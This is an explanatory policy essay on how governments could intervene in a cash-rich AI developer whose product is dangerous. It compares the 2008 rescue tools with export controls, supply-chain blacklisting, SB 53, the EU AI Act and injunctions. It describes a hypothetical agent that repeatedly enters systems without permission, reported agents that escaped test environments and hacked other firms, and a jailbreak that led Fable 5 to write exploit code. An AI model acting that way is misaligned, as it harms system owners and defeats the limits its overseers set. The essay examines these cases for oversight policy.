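# Intervening in a solvent AI developer whose conduct is dangerous

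## Why the rescue tools of 2008 do not fit a profitable AI developer

When a government intervenes in a company, public officials override the people who run it. They may order the company to stop an activity, replace its managers or take over the business. The best-known American cases of recent decades date from the financial crisis of 2008, when losses on home loans pushed several of the largest financial firms towards collapse within a few weeks. Officials lent to some of them, bought shares in others and took control of two.

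Most of the rescue tools of 2008 suited firms that were running out of money. A frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) can be dangerous while it has plenty of money. Suppose it sells an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) that keeps entering systems without permission, while the business thrives and nobody has asked for a rescue. Whether a government has leverage over such a company is a separate question from whether it can save a bank, but the events of 2008 are a good place to start because they show fairly plainly where the leverage came from then.

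### Solvency

A company is solvent if it can pay its debts as they fall due and its assets are worth more than its liabilities. Federal law applies both tests to debts owed to the United States. A debtor is insolvent if its debts exceed all its assets at a fair valuation, and is presumed insolvent if it is generally not paying its debts as they come due (U.S. Code, 2023).

A firm can pass one test and fail the other, because it can own more than it owes and still lack the cash to pay its debts on time. In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) was about a day from running out of cash. PropertyCasualty360 (2008) reported that its board described a company with more than $1 trillion in assets and "substantial equity" that could not turn enough of what it owned into cash in time. The board had an interest in making the balance sheet look strong, however, and a trial court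 later found that the shares would have been worth nothing without government help.

Neither test measures conduct. A company can pass both with ease while it does something reckless.

### What the government did in 2008

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made the emergency loans. Under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, it could lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the company could not get adequate credit elsewhere.

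The AIG loan was the most drastic use of that power. On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve (2008) authorized a two-year loan of up to $85 billion, secured on all of AIG's assets, with an interest rate 8.5 percentage points above a benchmark for lending between banks. In return, the government was to receive 79.9% of the company and a veto over dividends. Chief Judge Prost (2017) wrote in *Starr International Company v. US* that it was still the largest loan ever made under section 13(3) and the only one for which the government obtained shares.

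The Treasury Department made $250 billion available to inject capital into banks by buying their preferred stock, which pays its dividend before ordinary shares do and usually carries no vote. The first nine institutions to take part held about 55% of US banking assets, by the Treasury's count.

In a conservatorship, the government takes control of a firm to run and repair it, whereas in a receivership it winds the firm up. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy and guarantee a large share of American home loans, into conservatorship on September 6, 2008. It took over the powers of their managers, boards and shareholders, according to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*, while the Treasury promised to invest whatever would keep both solvent. The conservator's legal task was to put each firm in a "sound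 and solvent condition". Officials in some industries can also seize a solvent firm because of its conduct, but that was not why FHFA took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

### Where the leverage came from

On Friday, September 12, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion. The figure rose to $45 billion by Sunday, $75 billion by Monday and $93 billion by Tuesday, and AIG was due to run out of money on Wednesday. A group of private banks worked through a night on a $75 billion loan that would also have given the lenders 79.9% of the company, but decided it was too risky even on those terms.

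So when AIG's directors met on Tuesday evening, they could take the government's terms or file for bankruptcy. Eleven of the twelve voted to take them. The terms required the chief executive, Robert Willumstad, to leave, and he told the directors that the Treasury Secretary had set this condition.

According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), neither the New York Fed nor the Federal Reserve Board could make AIG accept the deal, and both considered that it might refuse. Timothy Geithner, who then ran the New York Fed, testified that a refusal would have ended the government's offers and that AIG would presumably have gone bankrupt. The brief calls for some caution because government lawyers wrote it to defeat a lawsuit by an AIG shareholder, Starr International, and argued in part that the deal was voluntary. But the parties did not dispute the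 directors' vote or the alternative they faced.

Starr's suit also left open whether the government may demand ownership in exchange for an emergency loan. The trial court held that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the shares, but awarded nothing because the loan had left shareholders better off. The appeals court vacated that holding without ruling on the question, because it found that the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders.

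The need was just as plain at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In *The Appointment of FHFA as Conservator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, FHFA's director, Lockhart (2008), told senators that each company had reported that it could not raise capital without the Treasury. Their only alternative was to stop new business and sell assets into a weak market. Both boards consented, both chief executives lost their jobs, and all lobbying stopped at once. Freddie Mac's filing a month earlier had still shown more capital than the law required, so a regulator need not wait for a firm to fail a formal test. Yet the five grounds Lockhart gave all concerned the companies' finances, the state of the markets or the companies' importance to home lending. FHFA also had a statute that let it appoint a conservator, which the Federal Reserve lacked with AIG.

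The nine banks are a difficult case because several of them did not obviously need the money. The Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, wanted healthy institutions to go first so that taking public capital would carry no stigma, and some had to be pressured, as MPR News' *Bush reveals new steps to steady banking industry* (2008) reported. The Federal Reserve (2008) publicly called the program voluntary. But CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009) quoted notes that officials had prepared for Paulson's meeting with the chief executives: if the offer did not appeal, "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". The notes do not establish what Paulson said at the meeting, and CNN wrote only that they seemed to show the banks had no choice. If the notes are a fair guide, though, the healthy banks took the money because a regulator supervised them constantly and they could not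 risk defying it.

Need, then, was the usual source of leverage in 2008 but not the only one.

### A developer that can refuse

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had $146.6 billion in liquidity on September 30, 2026, counting cash, short-term investments and an available credit line, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is more than one and a half times the original AIG loan. Calling the company profitable is less accurate, because it took in $17 billion that quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Liquidity matters more than profit for leverage, however, because a company with this much of it does not have to accept anyone's terms to survive in the short term.

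This could change, because Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, and a developer with obligations that large might one day need emergency funding. The government would then regain some of the leverage it had in 2008, but only if the developer was short of cash when its conduct was dangerous.

The Federal Reserve could not simply repeat its 2008 loan to AIG. Since a 2010 reform, it may lend in an emergency only through programs open to a broad group of borrowers, and under the current U.S. Code, a program meant to help one specific company avoid bankruptcy does not qualify. The law also excludes insolvent borrowers, and the Federal Reserve (2015) extended that exclusion to firms that are generally not paying their undisputed debts.

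Buying shares on the open market would not give officials control either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company formed by the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. A government that bought ordinary shares would get a claim on the profits but little say in decisions. AIG created a special block of voting stock for the Treasury's benefit because it was desperate.

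**A fictional company, with invented numbers,** makes it easier to test the available powers against one set of facts. It is a frontier AI developer in the United States with revenue of $100 million a day and $60 billion in cash, and it pays its debts on time. One of its products, an agent, earns $40 million a day after running costs. In two months of ordinary use, the company's agents acted outside the systems they had permission to use three times, causing $30 million of damage in total. The safety team asked for the product to be suspended, but the chief executive refused.

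The developer's cash equals 600 days of revenue. It could not have qualified for a loan under the old section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which required borrowers to be unable to get adequate credit from banks, because any bank would lend to it. If the Treasury offered to buy preferred stock in exchange for suspending the agent, the chief executive could decline and lose nothing.

### Why profit is a poor guide to safety

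A company can be profitable and still dangerous, because its accounts record what customers pay and what the company spends. Harm to anyone else shows up there only if the victims find out who caused it, sue and win. Success does give a company some reason to be careful, since it has a reputation to protect and can afford a large safety staff, whereas a failing firm may gamble because it has little left to lose.

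At the example firm, the owners of the systems that the agents entered bear the $30 million of damage, at least at first. If they recovered all of it from the firm, the firm would lose what the agent earns in 18 hours. The agent brought in about $2.4 billion over the two months, so full compensation would cost the firm a little over 1% of that, and an executive who looked only at the money would carry on.

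Liability may not deter larger harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and its shareholders ordinarily lose no more than their shares. Suppose, with odds chosen only for illustration, that the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $600 billion of damage, and that a ten-day suspension would remove the risk. The expected harm is $600 million and the suspension costs $400 million in lost earnings, so it is worth doing for society as a whole. But if the firm can pay only its $60 billion of cash, its own expected loss is $60 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the suspension. Even if victims could seize another $240 billion in other assets, the firm's expected loss would be $300 million, still less than the suspension would cost.

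Timing also discourages a suspension. The developer loses the $40 million a day as soon as it takes the product offline, while the accident may never happen, and customers who leave for a rival during the suspension may not return. Developers do face competition. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, and suggests that rivals' price cuts may account for some of the pressure. This is evidence about prices rather than carelessness, but it gives some idea of what a chief executive could lose by being the only one to pause.

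A developer's income statement gives a regulator little information about whether an AI product is safe. This does not mean that a profitable developer is more dangerous than a struggling one.

### Four instruments and a missing license

Supervisors of banks and nuclear reactors have instruments that work whether or not the firm needs money:

- A cease-and-desist order is a binding order to stop a practice and, if needed, to repair its effects.
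- A removal and prohibition order takes a person out of office and bars them from the industry.
- Prompt corrective action ties fixed restrictions on a bank to fixed levels of its capital.
- An emergency shutdown order halts an activity at once; in the version that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses, the immediately effective order, the license holder must obey before any hearing.

They look much better suited to the example firm than a loan does, but they were developed for firms that need permission to operate. In the United States, nobody may open a bank without a charter or run a commercial reactor without an NRC license, and firms that get this permission must accept inspection. Examiners read a bank's books and question its managers, and the NRC stations inspectors at the plants. A firm that defies its regulator risks losing the right to stay in business, which is presumably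 why a hint from the regulator had so much influence on nine healthy banks.

US AI developers hold no such license. Bills now in circulation suggest this, since they would create powers that a licensing system already provides. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a federal permit for work on "advanced" AI and give a new department complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure (Wilkins 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Both are proposals. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

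In the meantime, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may well find problems, but the companies hire them, and a voluntary accord gives no official the power to act on their findings. The government went further in an export-control letter of June 2026, but it relied on trade law to do so.

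The lack of inspection powers matters before anyone drafts an order. At the example firm, the most telling evidence is the safety team's request and the chief executive's refusal. A bank examiner who suspected something similar could ask for the correspondence and expect to get it. No federal inspector has a standing right to demand such records from an AI developer, so officials might learn of the refusal only from a leak, a lawsuit or a fourth incident.

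## Powers governments already have, and the first use of one

No US law gives officials a general power to order an AI developer to stop doing something dangerous. In June 2026 they instead used export controls, which restrict what goods and technology may leave the country, and within hours Anthropic took its two newest models offline worldwide. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had never before used these controls to cut off access to an AI model. So far this is the closest thing to a real intervention in a solvent developer.

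### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with much heavier safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

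Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading laboratory's models.

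Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a government caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. The written order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Some later accounts, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer, treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter, but in Axios' chronology the caller set that deadline hours before any legal order existed.

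Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy of the order seen by Bloomberg (News Times, 2026). The ban also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

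Daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls.

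### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, usually makes a new rule by publishing it and inviting comment. To act faster, the bureau can send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a license for a certain kind of transaction, effective immediately. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia received one in 2025.

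Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first lets the bureau require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a license to send the models out of the United States, to move them between or within foreign countries, or to release them to a foreign person in the United States. It could apply through the bureau's ordinary online portal. The order would last until the bureau revised or withdrew it.

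Neither provision fit the order easily. The military-intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, but Lutnick's order covered nationals of every foreign country and identified no military use that the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process.

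### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server elsewhere and returns only the answer. The model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the server, so it is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything to that person.

Rozenshtein thinks export law plainly covers the weights because they are the actual technology. But a control on the weights alone would mostly shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers and would not affect ordinary customers. The company might need some of those researchers to fix the flaw that worried the government.

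To regulate customers' access to a running model, the Commerce Department has to treat that access as an export. Inside the United States, it can try the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's country. According to the Harvard essay, answering a prompt releases neither. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The deemed export rule also does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

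The department's best reply is probably that access allows distillation. A group that asks a model an enormous number of questions can train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Access might therefore give away much of what makes the weights valuable. But the object-code exclusion supports the opposite conclusion, because there the bureau does not treat the possibility of laborious reconstruction as a release.

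The department could also argue that the answers themselves are technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. Users receive the answers, so release would not be in dispute. But this argument would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To defend the broader restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

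In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. That suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use. No court settled the question while the controls were in force. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which presumably gave Legion most of what it wanted.

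### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's fullest public account in a post on X the day after the order. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, the government worried that advanced cyber capabilities would reach people who should not have them. A Chinese group had reportedly already gained access to the model.

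Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated.

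Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and ran the comparison itself. But the comparison is specific, while Sacks offered a description and no test results. Jassy's remark about other laboratories' models also fits the view that the danger was not unique to Fable 5. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak.

That does not make the government's alarm at the time unreasonable. A trivial finding can be the first sign that safeguards are weaker than their designers believe, and these safeguards restricted a model that could break into software better than nearly all human experts. Officials had about a day to work out whether this finding was such a sign, and the company best placed to tell them also had the most to lose from a suspension.

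### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company would look for security risks and address them on its own initiative, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

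For the technical fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier in close contact with the government. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the researchers' view differed from that of the department's head, who had treated the safeguards as a threat to national security.

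For its part, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to any model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to assign technical staff to help them. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, supply computing power for government research and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

It also began drafting a scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for how severe a jailbreak is. The draft scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Officials and Anthropic had disagreed on June 12, particularly about the first two, and had no common measure to settle the disagreement.

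### The letter as a tool

The letter worked quickly. Jassy raised the alarm on Thursday, and by Friday night nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. Anthropic's wealth did not slow this down. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, but it still risked criminal penalties if it defied the letter. Bove suggests it had other reasons to end the dispute afterwards, including its heavy reliance on federal contracts and the share offering it was preparing.

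The letter was much less precise. The legal target was foreign access, but the order took a product away from everyone, including defenders who used it to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. It also covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. It applied to only one developer, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

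The next letter could instead stop too little. Anthropic shut its models down completely only because it could not tell which users were foreign. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can identify its foreign users could obey an identical order and keep serving Americans.

This would be a serious weakness at the example firm, because its agent does harm regardless of the user's nationality. Under an export order, American customers and the firm's American staff could still use the agent. Officials would also need a legal ground. The ones Lutnick used concern foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, whereas the complaint here is that the product damages other people's computers.

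Lutnick gave no specific reasons, so Anthropic had to infer what to fix from conversations and a report it believed was the relevant one. An unexplained order is also hard to contest and invites suspicion of political retaliation. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

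The order also set no conditions for lifting it. On June 18 the four House members asked what criteria the department would use to restore access, and who would decide. Those questions were settled in private negotiation. A promise to work on "protocols and standards" is too open-ended for either side to prove a breach easily, and when Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for the approved organizations, he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Congress and the California legislature are considering proposals for an explicit shutdown power, including the federal AI Kill Switch Act.

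### Blacklisting a supplier

Earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used another power against Anthropic. It wanted fewer restrictions on the company's AI, Claude, whereas the Commerce Department later wanted more. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.

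One of Hegseth's two threats was to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defense needs. He could have tried to use it to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Because the law is meant to increase what companies supply, it would be an awkward way to make one stop.

Hegseth carried out the other threat, designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Two statutes let officials exclude a vendor from government contracts on this ground, as Lawfare explains. President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

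Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts and has so far won in one and lost in the other. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

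The designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend it while the case continued, after weighing the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the military's needs during a conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the act and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed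 panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the courts finally decide, a designation can punish a developer but can't stop its dangerous conduct. The developer loses business from the government and from contractors on covered work, and the loss can be large. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the developer may still sell the same product to everyone else, so the example firm's agent would keep entering other people's systems as long as private customers paid for it.

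### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise certain safety concerns. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

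A developer that violates these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The example firm earns that in about 15 minutes. The act does not authorize anyone to take a model off the market.

SB 53 might not cover the example firm's conduct. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and the agents have so far caused $30 million of damage across three incidents. The attorney general would have a better case if the firm had promised in its own framework to suspend a product after incidents like these, though a prudent firm might promise less to avoid this liability. If the firm had made that promise, the chief executive's refusal to suspend the product would itself be a violation, but the remedy would still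 be a penalty.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If the tests raise serious concern about a Europe-wide risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are formally requests, a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example firm, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion.

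Under the AI Act, the Commission can therefore stop conduct as well as punish it. But the Act covers only the European market, so the firm could withdraw the agent there and keep selling it in the United States. The Commission also relies on the fine to make a developer comply, so its power is weaker against a firm that would rather pay.

The Commission has not yet used these powers to restrict a model, but it may soon begin its first formal cases. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described a reported inquiry by the Commission's AI Office into OpenAI and Anthropic, after agents from the two companies hacked other firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

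Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. The act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and the agents had escaped from test environments. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have little power over a developer's work before anyone knows what a new model can do. The example firm could not use this defense for an agent on sale in Europe, because its agents caused the damage in ordinary use.

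### Suing for an injunction

A court can issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, and can punish a company that disobeys for contempt. This requires no AI regulator or new statute. On November 12, 2026, Claims Journal reported, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an injunction against further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

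The nonprofits' lawsuit will be hard to win. A private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must show that it has lost money or property because of the practice, and a future danger has not yet caused any such loss. The plaintiffs are also asking a judge to halt an entire line of work at five companies, based on predictions that experts dispute. The state's attorney general can sue under the same law without having lost anything, so a suit by that office over one product, with a record of actual incidents, would have a better chance.

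The owners of the systems that the example firm's agents entered are in a stronger position than the nonprofits. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of unauthorized access seek an injunction as well as damages. But the act covers only intentional access, and the firm would answer that it never intended its agents to enter those systems. That answer becomes less convincing with each incident, especially once the chief executive has refused the safety team's request to suspend the product. The victims might learn of that refusal only after months of litigation, though. In an urgent case, a judge can issue a temporary order within days, based on whatever evidence the plaintiffs have by then.

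### Voluntary commitments and informal requests

On June 2, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement. Anthropic had given the government an early look at the model, but this did not prevent the suspension.

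After June 12, other developers had reason to take such invitations seriously. The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and on June 26 the company released it only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained mildly in public that the process was not optimal. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is truly voluntary when the alternative may be a sudden export order. The healthy banks of 2008 were in a similar position when officials offered them capital they did not need.

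The voluntary White House accord of September 29 adds little to these powers. Its signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire auditors and, as Reuters reported, to set up internal safety teams by the end of December. A signatory that lied to the public about keeping these promises might face a deception claim, but that would punish only the lie, and the company could still leave the accord and continue its dangerous conduct.

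Officials can also ask a company to stop. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies did not announce a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

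## Deciding when conduct is dangerous enough to act

A law that authorizes an intervention usually includes a trigger, a finding of fact that an official must make before acting. If Congress gave an official the power to suspend the example firm's agent, that official would have to decide whether three incidents and $30 million of damage were enough or wait for something worse. Bank and reactor regulators can act before a loss occurs, but the findings they must make differ a good deal between the two industries, and the people drafting AI bills have not settled on either model.

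### Unsafe or unsound practices

A US bank supervisor can act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" before it causes any loss. The statute does not define the term. When Congress gave supervisors the power to issue cease-and-desist orders in 1966, members of both chambers read into the record a memorandum by John Horne, who chaired the board that oversaw savings associations. His definition, reprinted in the Federal Register (2026), covers any action or failure to act that is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation". The "possible consequences", if the conduct continued, must also be "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that run the insurance funds.

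The standard of proof is low, since a consequence only has to be possible and an abnormal risk counts as well as actual damage. But the risk or damage must be to the bank, its owners or its insurer. A practice that hurt other people would qualify only if it also hurt the bank, for example through lawsuits.

Some courts have read the term more narrowly. In *Gulf Federal* (1981), a savings association had charged borrowers more interest than their contracts allowed, and the board argued that this could make the public lose confidence in the association. The Fifth Circuit appeals court accepted Horne's memorandum as the authoritative definition but rejected the board's argument, because accepting it would lead to "open-ended supervision" of whether customers found their contracts fair. Later decisions referred to practices that "threaten the financial integrity" of an institution, or to abnormal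 risk to its financial stability.

Two of the three federal bank supervisors have now adopted a narrow reading by rule. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, proposed the rule in October 2025 and published the final version on September 1, 2026. It took effect on November 2. A practice must still be imprudent, but it must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

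The largest change is from "possible" to "likely". The two agencies asked the public whether to define "likely" with a number, such as 10% or 51%, but decided against it because nobody can quantify future events that precisely. They said only that the probability must be more than speculative. Several commenters objected that supervisors could no longer address unlikely but very costly risks. Another pointed out that a large bank might cause a problem for everyone else without suffering much itself. The agencies replied in the Federal Register notice that risk to the financial system is separate from the soundness of a bank.

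A court could still strike the rule down. Legal and Public Policy Research (2025) argued in a comment letter that Congress had adopted Horne's definition and left the agencies no discretion to replace it, especially since the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of statutes in 2024. The letter also called *Gulf Federal* a poor precedent because the Supreme Court had later rejected its reasoning. The letter opposes the rule, but its point about Horne is strong because supervisors had used that definition for decades, and the letter reports finding no court that had used the new one.

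The example firm is treated differently under the old and new definitions. The $30 million of damage so far is 0.05% of its cash, too little to materially harm its finances. The agent also has an illustrative one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $600 billion of damage. Because that would bankrupt the firm, it is an abnormal risk under Horne's definition. It would not count as likely harm to the firm under the 2026 rule, because the probability is too low.

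An AI version of the rule could keep most of the wording but replace the deposit insurance fund with the public. Officials would then have to show that a practice was likely to present a material risk of loss to the public, which is much easier than showing that a loss was likely.

Officials would still have to prove imprudence, which may be harder at an AI developer than at a bank. Bankers have had a long time to form accepted standards for lending, yet the bank agencies refused to list them and left the matter to examiners' judgment. Officials could cite the request from the example firm's safety team, but the firm would answer that its rivals sell similar agents. Bank supervisors reserve the right to call a widespread practice imprudent, and an AI regulator would probably need the same right.

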